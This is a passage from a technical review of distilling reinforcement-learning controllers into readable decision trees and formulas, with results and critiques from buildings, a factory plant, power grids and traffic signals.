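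Experiments give conflicting results on how much the weights help. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with plain DAgger. (A node is a test or a leaf, so a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves.) But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found no difference on average between the two methods for Pong trees of the same size. They suggest that their result may differ from the earlier one because their teacher's estimates of $Q^*$ were poor, because of the kinds of test they allowed, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that for small trees, plain distillation performs about as well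 as VIPER.

The evidence for collecting data in the student's own states is also mixed. Li and colleagues limited Pong trees to a size of 80. VIPER scored −7.6 when it used only data from the teacher's runs, against a perfect score of 21. Their own method, combined with VIPER but still using only the teacher's runs, did about as well as full VIPER. So in Pong, evaluating each action separately could make up for the lack of data from the student's states. But this is only one task, and a tree trained without data from its own mistakes may do worse in a plant where the consequences of actions take longer to appear.

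### Soft trees and what hardening breaks

CART chooses splits by search because gradient descent cannot train an ordinary tree. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision at all, and then suddenly changes one completely. A soft tree removes these jumps. Each node combines all the readings and sends a state to the right with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot s+b)}}$$

and to the left with probability $1-p(s)$. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree's output $\pi_{\text{tree}}$ is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them.

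To distil a network into a soft tree, the program adjusts all the weights and leaf values to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher $\pi^*$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_s \sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{tree}}(a\mid s)}$$

The loss is zero only if the tree gives the same probabilities as the teacher in every recorded state. If the teacher runs one chiller with probability 0.9, a tree that gives 0.8 has a loss of about 0.04 in that state, and one that gives 0.5 has a loss of about 0.37. The tree therefore also learns which of the teacher's choices were nearly ties. Researchers can also train soft trees by RL without a teacher.

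Soft trees are hard to read because every node uses all the readings and every state passes down every branch. To get IF-THEN rules, the engineer has to harden the tree by keeping only the reading with the largest weight in each node, replacing the node's smooth curve with a threshold, and keeping only the most probable action in each leaf.

Either change can alter what the controller does. Suppose a node goes right when $0.6\,T + 0.5\,L$ is positive, where $T$ is the outdoor temperature and $L$ the cooling load, both measured relative to their averages. On a cool day with a full building, $T=-1$ and $L=2$, so the sum is 0.4 and the node favours the right branch. After hardening, the node tests only $T$, which is negative, so it goes left. A soft tree can also blend its leaves. If it gives equal weight to a leaf for 42°F and a leaf for 46°F, it outputs 44°F, which the hardened tree cannot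 produce.

In practice, hardening can make a tree perform much worse. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) tried readable versions of trees trained this way on 13 small problems, and left them out of the comparison because they did no better than a random policy. That result covers one method, but in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) also report a large loss from hardening on a pendulum swing-up task.

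### Optimising the tree directly

An eight-leaf tree cannot reproduce a complicated teacher, even with a perfect imitation algorithm. But a simpler strategy may achieve almost the same return, as in the Rashomon argument, and a direct search for a good tree could find it.

Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, finds the best tree of a given size exactly. It requires a complete list of the plant's states and the probability $P(s\mid s',a)$ that action $a$ in state $s'$ leads to state $s$. The unknowns include $x_{s,a}$, which is how often the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. A solver maximises

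$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes the number of departures from each state equal the number of arrivals. Further yes-or-no variables choose one test for each node and one action for each leaf, and force $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree prescribes action $a$ in state $s$. The solver reports an upper limit on the return as it works, so it can eventually prove that no better tree of that size exists.

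The table compares OMDT with VIPER on six of the 13 problems. All trees have at most eight leaves, and VIPER had an optimal teacher. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is that of the best policy of any size.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, after 2 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic lights at one junction | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
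| Crossing a frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Two-reading puzzle (XOR) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems and came close to the unrestricted optimum on eight. VIPER scored low on the XOR puzzle because the puzzle has the same structure as the damper example. On the frozen lake, the teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the map, and VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher there. The student tree never reached that side, and fell into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid.

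Exact search can be too slow even for noughts and crosses. The game has 2,424 states, and after two hours OMDT had still not caught up with VIPER, which took 21 seconds. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The chiller plants in the cooling trials supplied 50 sensor readings, and even if each reading had only two levels, there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations. An engineer could use OMDT for a small decision, such as how many machines to run given a few levels of load, but not for the whole plant.

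Gradient methods don't prove that the tree is optimal, but they need only a simulator. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents one such method, DTPO, which starts with a single-leaf tree that chooses actions at random. In each round, DTPO runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculates how the probability of each action should change to increase the reward, and uses CART to fit a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective. The experiments used 1,500 rounds. Each round can replace every test in the tree, so early mistakes in its structure can be corrected. The tree still needs a small rounding step at the end, so that each leaf keeps only its most probable action, but DTPO tests rounded trees throughout training and returns the best one.

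With 16 leaves, DTPO scored 494 at balancing a pole on a cart, about the same as a PPO network (493) and well above VIPER (367), whose teacher scored only 306. On a version of the pendulum task, where higher is also better, VIPER scored −207, far better than DTPO's −628, and PPO scored −149. Direct optimisation therefore avoids the limits of a poor teacher but also gives up the guidance of a good one.

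Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains the tree with PPO and uses hard tests from the start, each of which sends the state either left or right based on a single reading. The gradient calculation treats each test as a smooth curve, so the gradient is only approximate, but the trained tree can run without having its tests hardened afterwards. Changing a test near the top of the tree sends many states down new paths, which makes training unstable, so SYMPOL collects more experience per update as training goes on. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, and Marton and colleagues report returns comparable to those of neural networks on most of their tasks.

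DTPO and SYMPOL still train a neural network to estimate future returns. As with the RL-tuned PID controllers, the plant doesn't need this network once training ends.

### Size and return

A tree can be larger than necessary if each test uses only one reading. If a valve should open when the room is warmer than the outdoor air, the boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line on a chart of the two temperatures. A tree that tests one temperature at a time has to approximate that line with a staircase, and each step needs more tests. Kohler and colleagues also allow tests on the difference between two readings, so this example needs only one test, which an operator can still read. Searching for a tree then takes longer, because 50 sensors have 1,225 such differences.

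With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. They also matched their teachers on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found a similar split between tasks, using Kohler and colleagues' approach with trees of up to 1,024 leaves before any pruning. The trees matched their teachers on Swimmer and on driving a car up a hill, and scored higher on one version of a moon-landing task (233 against 149). They scored much lower than their teachers on HalfCheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and Walker2d (1,815 against 3,917). In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a distilled tree also outscored its teacher on a simulated power grid.

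The number of leaves alone does not explain these results. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and kept 96 percent of its teacher's return, but that teacher scored only 4,189, so the smaller tree from 2026 achieved a higher return. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are hard for trees because the controller has to set several motor torques at once, each on a continuous scale, while a leaf can only give one fixed combination. A chiller plant with 12 setpoints poses the same difficulty, although its setpoints may not need such fine adjustment.

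### Extracting trees for several controllers

Some systems have several controllers that affect one another, such as the traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. An engineer could apply VIPER to each controller separately while neural networks operate the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach IVIPER. It suits a system where only one controller will become a tree. If trees replace all the networks, each tree has to work with controllers that behave differently from those it was trained with.

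MAVIPER, the second algorithm, trains the trees together. It collects data while the trees run all the controllers, and adds one level to every tree before starting the next level. Before choosing a split, it predicts what the other trees would do once finished in each recorded state. It drops states where too few trees would choose correctly, because one controller's good action may be of little use there if its partners fail. The weights also change, and now measure how much worse the outcome would be if one controller took its worst action, averaged over the possible actions of the others.

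In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets at once. Using trees of depth 4 against a range of opponents, they succeeded 33 percent of the time when trained with IVIPER and 77 percent with MAVIPER. This may be because both IVIPER defenders mostly tested their position relative to the same target, while each MAVIPER defender concentrated on a different one. These were short games with three or four agents. A network of traffic signals would have many more controllers, and their actions would take longer to affect one another.

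## What is lost when decision trees control buildings?

A decision tree that poorly copies the neural network it replaces can waste energy, make rooms uncomfortable, or both. A fair test has to measure energy use and comfort while the tree itself controls the building.

### Twenty-two rules for an office in Turin

*Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a simulated five-zone, 511 m² office in Turin. The office's air-handling unit mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, cools the mixture with a chilled-water coil, and sends it through ducts to each zone. Every half hour, a neural network set the chilled-water temperature, the opening of the coil's valve, and the position of the outdoor-air damper. Standard rules controlled the fan and each zone's damper.

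The researchers trained the network with SAC on 20 repetitions of the same July, starting from data that the standard rules had produced. They then ran the trained network through that July once more, recorded its decisions, and fitted one tree to each of the three actions. The trees have 7, 6 and 9 leaves, so together they make 22 rules. In plain words, the rule that most often set the water temperature is:

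> IF the supply air is below 13°C, AND the core zone's damper is at most 68 percent open, AND the outdoor temperature will be at least 19°C in two hours, AND it will be above 23°C in four hours, THEN set the water to 12.5°C.

Razzano and colleagues compared the trees with the network and with two control sequences from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The 2006 sequence follows fixed schedules for air temperature and duct pressure. The newer Guideline 36 gradually reduces fan and cooling output until a zone can no longer hold its temperature, then steps the output up again.

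| Controller | Fan (kWh) | Chiller (kWh) | Total (kWh) | Temperature violations (°C) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 213 | 966 | 1,179 | 9.9 |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 179 | 967 | 1,146 | 14.8 |
| Neural network | 71 | 867 | 938 | 0.6 |
| Three trees | 73 | 894 | 967 | 4.1 |

The trees used 3 percent more electricity than the network. Compared with Guideline 36, the trees saved 179 kWh, or 86 percent of the 208 kWh that the network saved. Violations rose almost sevenfold but stayed well below those of either ASHRAE sequence. If the 4.1-degree total adds up the deviations in every zone at every half-hour step, as the network's reward does, it covers more than 2,000 readings, and few people in the office would notice the deviations.

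About half of the network's saving came from the fan, which the network did not control. Its actions left the zone dampers wider open, so the fan worked against less resistance. The trees reproduced this effect almost perfectly, and the chiller accounted for nearly all of their extra energy use.

One of the seven water-temperature rules never fired. It sets the warmest water, 14°C, when the supply air is at least 14.5°C and the east zone is no warmer than 24°C. The building had reached these conditions under the network's control, but never did under the trees'. Chillers use less energy when they supply warmer water, so the unused rule may explain part of the chiller's extra consumption. This is a mild case of the drift that DAgger corrects, but Razzano and colleagues trained the trees only on data from the network's own run.

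A neighbouring rule has the same conditions as the one above, except that the temperature in four hours will be 23°C or less, and it sets the water to 11°C. Oddly, then, the controller supplies colder water when cooler weather is forecast, whereas the ASHRAE controllers in this test lowered the water temperature as the outdoor temperature rose. One possible explanation is that a cool forecast served as a sign of early morning, when the unit has to cool the building before people arrive. If so, the rule could also send needlessly cold water on a cool afternoon. An engineer reading the rules can raise this question before installing them, but would need a well-chosen test to find the same pattern in the network.

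The 3 percent loss applies to a narrow case. The network was trained, and the rules extracted and tested, on the same simulated July, so the trees were never tested on an unfamiliar month. They also received the true future outdoor temperature, whereas real forecasts contain errors. The ASHRAE sequences were not fitted to that July. Guideline 36 saved only 3 percent compared with the 2006 sequence, although Razzano and colleagues cite a study in which it saved 31 percent on average compared with simpler rules. The two figures have different baselines, but they suggest that Guideline 36 had little opportunity to produce savings in this office.

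### Distilling a noisy planner

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) starts from a different kind of teacher, which plans ahead as MPC does but uses a neural model of the building. At each 15-minute step, the teacher draws 1,000 random sequences of 20 setpoints, predicts the outcome of each, and applies the first setpoint of the best sequence.

Because the draws are random, the planner's choices vary even under identical conditions. The researchers ran it ten times through the same simulated day with the same weather. At one time step, it had more than a 10 percent chance of choosing the lowest heating setpoint, 15°C, and more than a 10 percent chance of choosing the highest, 22°C. This is probably because the first setpoint is only one of 20 in a sequence, so a good sequence can begin with a poor choice.

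To remove this noise, An and colleagues ran the planner many times in each state and recorded the setpoint it chose most often. If 100 runs gave 21°C 30 times and no other setpoint more than 15 times, the record for that state would be 21°C. They then fitted a tree to these records with CART. The states came from the building's historical data, with slight random changes so that the records would also cover conditions close to past ones. Covering all conditions evenly would have taken far too long, because 20 levels for each of five inputs make 3.2 million combinations, which would need 444 hours at half a second each.

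The tests used a five-zone building in a simulated January, once with Pittsburgh's weather and once with Tucson's. An and colleagues compared the tree with CLUE, an earlier planning controller from the same group. They report that the tree's energy savings, measured against the building's default rules, were 68.4 percent larger than CLUE's. That figure averages two very different results.

| City | CLUE's saving (kWh per month) | Tree's saving (kWh per month) | Relative gain |
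|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pittsburgh | 129.6 | 149.6 | 15% |
| Tucson | 32.5 | 71.8 | 121% |

The gains of 15 and 121 percent average about 68 percent, mostly because of Tucson, where CLUE saved so little that a modest improvement looks large. Across both cities, the tree saved 221 kWh and CLUE saved 162 kWh, a gain of 37 percent. Total consumption fell by a much smaller percentage than any of these, since the tree used only 20 kWh less than CLUE in Pittsburgh and 39 kWh less in Tucson over the month. Comfort improved by 14.8 percent on average, so the tree did not save energy by sacrificing comfort overall.

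The tree that outperformed the planner differs from it in two ways: it is readable, and it follows the planner's most frequent choice. The planner could also follow its most frequent choice without a tree. An and colleagues needed 16.8 seconds on average to produce one record of that choice, which would fit within a 15-minute step. Without a test of the planner used this way, the tree's gain may come entirely from the repeated sampling.

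The researchers put no limit on the depth of the trees, which grew to 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson. Much of this size seems unnecessary, because performance stopped improving after about 100 recorded decisions while the trees kept growing with more data. A tree fitted to 100 records can have at most 100 leaves, or 199 nodes in total.

### Checking every leaf

Even a tree of this size has an advantage over a network, because a program can examine the tree's leaves one at a time. An and colleagues require the setpoint to be below a room's current temperature if the room is above the comfort range (20 to 23.5°C in winter), and above the current temperature if the room is below the range.

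For each leaf, the program follows the path from the top of the tree and collects the thresholds along the way. For example, a leaf might handle only rooms colder than 19.5°C and set the heating to 18°C. A room at 19°C would then get no heat, so the leaf fails, and the program replaces the leaf's setpoint with the middle of the comfort range.

The check found no faults in the Pittsburgh tree. In the Tucson tree it corrected 88 of the 1,646 leaves, about 5 percent, all of them for rooms that were too cold. The correction needed no retraining and left every other leaf unchanged. Retraining a network to fix 88 faults could alter its behaviour elsewhere, so local repair is a practical reason to prefer the tree, even if nobody reads all of it.

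An and colleagues describe the result as a 100 percent guarantee, but the printed algorithm skips some leaves. It checks a leaf only if all the temperatures the leaf handles are outside the comfort range, so it would miss a leaf that handles rooms between 19 and 21°C, even if the setpoint were 18°C. Splitting such leaves at 20°C would fix this. The guarantee also covers only the direction of the setpoint, not whether the heating is powerful enough to warm the room.

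### One safe step and many

Rooms that are already comfortable need a different check, which tests whether they will stay comfortable. An and colleagues draw typical states and use the learned model of the building to predict the temperature one step ahead, after the tree acts. They argue that this is equivalent to following each room for many steps. In these predictions, the tree kept the room in range in 94.6 percent of cases for Pittsburgh and 95.1 percent for Tucson.

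The two checks agree when the score is 100 percent, because if every comfortable state leads to another comfortable state, the room can never leave the range. Below 100 percent, they can differ greatly. If a room fails later, the one-step check will catch the failure in the state just before it happens, as the proof states, but many earlier states may lead to that one, and the check counts all of them as safe.

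Suppose a faulty controller lets a room cool by a quarter of a degree at every step. The safe range, 20 to 23.5°C, contains 15 temperatures a quarter of a degree apart. The room is still in range one step after starting at any of the highest 14, so the one-step score is 93 percent. But it leaves the range within 15 steps, or less than four hours, wherever it starts, so the score over 15 steps is zero.

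If each step carried an independent 5 percent risk of leaving the comfortable range, only about 44 percent of rooms would stay comfortable for four hours. The real trees are probably much better than this, but their risks depend on the temperature and the weather, so a one-step score can't show how they perform over many steps. Measuring that would require simulating longer runs with a separate model of the building. The planner that supplied the tree's training data used the same learned model as the check, so an error in that model could distort both the data and the check.

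### A factory where the copies failed

The worst losses come from a simulated factory plant that supplies both heating and cooling. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues trained a network to run six machines, including a heat pump, a boiler and a chiller, alongside hot and cold water tanks. They measured performance as a unitless cost, which over the training year was 31,648 under the conventional rules and 25,322 under the network, a reduction of 20 percent.

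The researchers recorded the network's decisions every three minutes for that year and fitted trees to them, trying both one tree for the whole plant and a separate tree for each machine. With a depth limit of 10, the single tree cost 222,590 and the separate trees cost 264,538. Without a limit, the costs fell to 159,775 and 147,891. Even the best version cost almost six times as much as the network and more than four times as much as the conventional rules it was meant to improve on.

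The method alone does not explain the failure. When Stobert and colleagues used it to copy the conventional rules, the trees recovered those rules and cost about 32,000. The network's behaviour was evidently much harder to copy. Trees without a depth limit can match almost every recorded decision, yet those trained to copy the network failed even in the year the records came from. Small differences from the network's decisions probably led the storage tanks into conditions missing from the records.

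Using a separate tree for each machine and month, 72 in all, reduced the total cost for the year to 31,966, still slightly worse than the conventional rules. The cost matched the network's exactly in six of the twelve months. In a new year, however, the same trees cost about seven times as much as the network. The March trees, which had been perfect in training, cost 19,626 against the network's 1,761. Stobert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

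These trees learned only from the network's own runs. Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control* that ordinary imitation of this kind also degrades when the student runs a simulated building, and that adding data as DAgger does makes control more stable. Their student is a sequence model, which is no easier to read than the teacher, so the result supports the training method but doesn't show whether a small tree could have handled the factory.

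### Heat pumps, sensors and batteries

Small trees may be better suited to homes, which have fewer machines to coordinate. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a network that chose among five power levels for a simulated heat pump. The network had only four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lower comfort limit.

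Van Puyvelde and colleagues built on *Distill2Explain* (2024), which they credit with introducing the distillation of soft trees (trees with gradual tests) to energy control. In that approach, every branch has the same depth, so each extra level doubles the number of leaves, and training is sometimes unstable. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead grow the tree one node at a time. They find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the network's and split it, leaving the nodes above it fixed, so branches that already copy the network well stay short.

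The comparison covered uneven and full trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, using two months of data for training and 14 separate days for testing. With enough nodes, the uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. The published comparison uses a single reward that combines discomfort with electricity cost, so it doesn't show whether the remaining loss would mean higher electricity costs or more discomfort.

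Some extracted trees have never been tested as controllers. In the Vienna thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) studied an existing network that used 37 inputs to control a simulated office. Trees of depth 6 chose the same control strategy as the network in 90 percent of cases. Their temperature setpoints differed from the network's by 0.78°C on average, but by 1.81°C in one zone. Stieger had no access to the simulator, so he could only compare recorded decisions. Given the factory results, 90 percent agreement is weak evidence of how the office would run under the trees.

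The trees did show what the network responded to. Their first tests mostly checked carbon dioxide, which Stieger interprets as a sign that people are present. An operator who knows this can anticipate that a faulty sensor or an open window might make a full room look empty. Stieger also kept the network but replaced all but nine of its inputs with their averages. The network still chose the same strategy in 97 percent of cases, so the office may need far fewer sensors whether or not a tree replaces the network.

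*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses trees only to explain networks that manage a battery, with recorded data from a campus building in Karlsruhe. The networks would still control the battery, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations still applies. The researchers also fitted a tree to the existing battery controller's behaviour because they had no simple description of its logic, so conventional control can evidently be a black box too.

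### Rules extracted from MPC

Trees can also learn from MPC instead of a neural network. MPC can produce thousands of example decisions, and a tree fitted to them runs without an optimiser or, unless its rules use forecasts, a forecast service. Razzano and colleagues review simulations by Yu and Pavlak in which extracted rules kept up to 97 percent of MPC's energy saving and 92 percent of its cost saving, with similar comfort. In another study, rules for opening windows kept 70 to 90 percent of the saving, and rules for smart glazing came within about 1 percent of MPC's performance. Cho and Park extracted rules from a deep RL controller for an office cooling system and found a difference of only 1.2 percent in energy savings.

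The same review describes a field study by Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison in 27 rooms of an institutional building. MPC saved 42 percent during the cooling season, compared with 27 percent for the extracted rules. During the heating season, the rules saved more than MPC, at 33 percent compared with 18 percent.

The table puts the main results side by side. For Pittsburgh and Tucson, the comparison is with CLUE.

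| Building or plant | Controller compared | Energy or cost with trees or rules | Comfort with trees or rules | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin office | Neural network | 3% more energy | Violations up from 0.6 to 4.1°C | Simulated July |
| Pittsburgh building | Planner | Saving up from 129.6 to 149.6 kWh | 14.8% better, averaged over both cities | Simulated January |
| Tucson building | Planner | Saving up from 32.5 to 71.8 kWh | 14.8% better, averaged over both cities | Simulated January |
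| Factory plant | Neural network | 5.8 to 10.4 times the cost | – | Simulated training year |
| Yu and Pavlak's buildings | MPC | Up to 97% of energy saving kept | Similar | Simulation |
| 27 rooms, cooling | MPC | Saving down from 42% to 27% | – | Real building |
| 27 rooms, heating | MPC | Saving up from 18% to 33% | – | Real building |

Only the 27-room study tested extracted rules in a real building, and those rules came from MPC. None of the trees in the table that were distilled from neural networks has run real equipment. The field results are also hard to interpret, because the rules saved 15 percentage points more than MPC in the heating season and 15 fewer in the cooling season. Extracted rules can outperform the original controller if they happen to remove its mistakes, as the most frequent setpoint may have done in Tucson. But weather, occupants and the choice of rooms can also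 shift measured savings by this much, as the wide intervals in the Indiana house trial showed. The study is therefore only weak evidence that rules outperform MPC in heating or lose a third of its savings in cooling.

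## Do interpretable controllers work in grids, traffic and data networks?

Outside buildings, most of the evidence also comes from simulation. One important exception is a short formula that helps place computing jobs in Google's data centres. Many control tasks in these areas have a fixed list of actions instead of setpoints on a continuous scale, which suits decision trees.

### Disconnecting customers in an emergency

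After a short circuit on a power grid, the voltage nearby can stay low because electric motors slow down and draw more current. Utilities respond with under-voltage load shedding, which disconnects some customers so the voltage recovers for the rest. The controller has seconds to decide where to cut and by how much, and it must cut enough to avoid a wider collapse without blacking out people unnecessarily. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups existing approaches into fixed rules, optimisation and learning. Engineers usually write the rules in advance for a worst case or a few typical conditions, so they may fit a real emergency poorly.

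*Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a readable substitute for a learned policy. The researchers distilled a deep RL agent that sheds load into an oblique decision tree. Instead of comparing one measurement with a threshold, each test in an oblique tree uses a weighted sum of measurements, such as the voltages $V_1, \dots, V_n$ at different substations:

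$$w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 + \dots + w_nV_n < c$$

One such test can replace a whole staircase of ordinary ones, so the oblique tree can be much smaller.

However, each test is harder to read. Suppose a test averages the voltages at two substations and sheds load if the result is below 90 percent. At 88 and 90 percent, the average is 89 and the controller sheds load. At 75 and 106 percent, the average is 90.5 and it does nothing, although the voltage at one substation is dangerously low. An operator can spot this problem when there are only two voltages. With 40 measurements, a tree of ten tests would have 400 weights, and many different faults could produce the same sum. Designers can make the tests easier to read by forcing most weights to zero.

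The study reports that its tree outperformed the RL agent, an ordinary tree and an earlier type of oblique tree. But the abstract gives no figures and also describes the tree's performance as "comparable" to the network's, so the gain may be small. The researchers suggest using the tree to explain decisions to dispatchers, or to run load shedding on field devices with too little computing power for a network. The second use seems more realistic, since a dispatcher could not check dozens of weights during an emergency.

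### Rerouting power through substations

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* has fuller results for a slower task. When a line nears its thermal limit, operators can sometimes relieve it by changing the connections inside a substation, which sends power along other paths without disconnecting any customers. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the controller can choose among 219 switching actions every five minutes.

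The teacher was a neural network trained with PPO. The researchers recorded its decisions only when at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to them. They then ran each controller through 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Episodes completed | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| No action | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural network | 37 | 4,530 |
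| Tree | 59 | 5,584 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than its teacher, although it matched the teacher's most probable action in only 78 percent of test states. One of several explanations the researchers offer is that training had not fully settled the network, which still chose actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They did not report results for a network that always takes its most probable action, so removing the randomness might account for much of the gain, as with the planner in Tucson.

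The task also needed few distinct actions. One leaf covers about 90 percent of the recorded samples and prescribes the same change at one substation. Most of the smaller leaves prescribe a change at another substation. The tree mainly checks how the substations are connected, while the neural network responds mostly to the load on each line. Operators may find the tree's tests natural, but the tree could do badly if a familiar set of connections occurred with unfamiliar loads. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit.

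A controller that does nothing is also a weak baseline. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stronger one, a greedy agent that waits until a line's load passes a threshold, simulates the available actions one step ahead and picks the best. According to the survey, an RL agent that comes close to this baseline is usually quite good. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that successful entries in competitions on simulated grids typically combine expert rules, RL and simulation, and that an expert system came second in 2021. The greedy agent is also fairly transparent, because an engineer can look up the predicted line loads behind each choice. Without a comparison between the tree and the greedy agent, nobody can tell whether the tree adds anything to simple simulation.

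### Traffic signals

Traffic engineers already have a strong readable baseline. A signal controller chooses a phase, which is a set of movements that get a green light together. The MaxPressure rule compares the queue before the junction, $q^{\text{up}}$, with the queue on the road beyond it, $q^{\text{down}}$, for each movement $\ell$ that a phase serves. In the version that *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) uses, the score of phase $a$ is

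$$P(a)=\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal L(a)} \max\left(0,\; q_\ell^{\text{up}} - q_\ell^{\text{down}}\right)$$

and the phase with the highest score gets the green light. Suppose the north–south phase serves one queue of 12 cars with 4 cars on the road beyond, and another of 6 cars with 9 beyond. Its score is 8 + 0 = 8. If the east–west phase serves queues of 7 and 5 with 1 and 2 cars beyond, its score is 6 + 3 = 9. East–west goes first, although fewer cars are waiting, because they have more room to leave.

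Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, looked for better scoring formulas, using five types of deep RL controller as teachers. A language model proposes formulas, and a review step sends back any that break basic traffic principles, for example by lowering a phase's priority as its queue grows. The method then adds a constant for each phase at each junction, chosen to increase agreement with the teacher. It scores each resulting formula by giving equal weight to this agreement and to travel time in a simulator, and the language model revises the formulas that score better.

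At one junction in Hangzhou, the final formula adds the pressure on a phase, the largest pressure on any of its movements, a small bonus for keeping the current phase, and a constant. Average travel time was 84.0 with the formula, 86.0 with the neural network and 104.0 with MaxPressure, the classical rule, so the formula kept all of the network's advantage. MaxPressure chose the same phase as the network in 81 percent of decisions, but trips took 21 percent longer than with the network.

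The wider results are less even. Xie and colleagues tested seven road networks with five traffic patterns each, or 35 cases per teacher. In the table, a positive change means the formula gave shorter travel times than its teacher.

| Teacher | Average improvement in travel time | Cases at least as good | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLight | 11.5% | 17 of 35 | 71% |
| FRAP | 11.8% | 24 of 35 | 63% |
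| MPLight | 0.5% | 21 of 35 | 73% |
| TinyLight | −8.4% | 21 of 35 | 64% |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | −18.1% | 15 of 35 | 84% |
| EcoLight, any phase | 22.7% | 30 of 35 | 48% |

Formulas distilled from CoLight did worse than their teacher in more than half the cases, so the average improvement must come from a few large gains. EcoLight can only keep the current phase or switch to the next one. Formulas limited to the same two options matched its choices most often but had the worst travel times, which Xie and colleagues attribute to switching errors that accumulate. Formulas that could pick any phase did much better than EcoLight, but they also had more options than EcoLight.

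The search also scored its candidates in the same simulation that produced these results, so the results could overstate how well the chosen formulas perform. On traffic patterns that the search had not used, formulas from FRAP still shortened travel times by 11.8 percent and those from MPLight by 0.6 percent. The gains are therefore not just overfitting, although the new patterns differed from the recorded traffic only by random shifts in departure times of up to a minute either way. On entirely different road networks, FRAP's formulas cut travel times by 54 percent compared with FRAP itself. But the neural networks can perform badly outside the setting they were trained in, and Xie and colleagues caution that beating them there is little evidence of good control in absolute terms.

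Earlier systems, including GPLight+ and SymLight from 2025, search for readable traffic-signal policies without an existing controller to imitate. Xie and colleagues gave adapted versions of these systems the same recorded MPLight decisions that their own method used. Their method still had the lowest average travel time on new road networks.

Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, instead use the pressure rule itself to choose signal phases. They combine several versions of the rule and use RL to learn how to weight them under current traffic and sensor conditions. This structure is meant to preserve the classical rule's guarantee that queues do not grow without limit. An operator who knows the weights can check the phase choice, but may not be able to tell why the learned policy chose those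 weights. Ma and Zhang's PID controller, with its network-tuned gains, has the same limitation.

### Video streaming and data traffic

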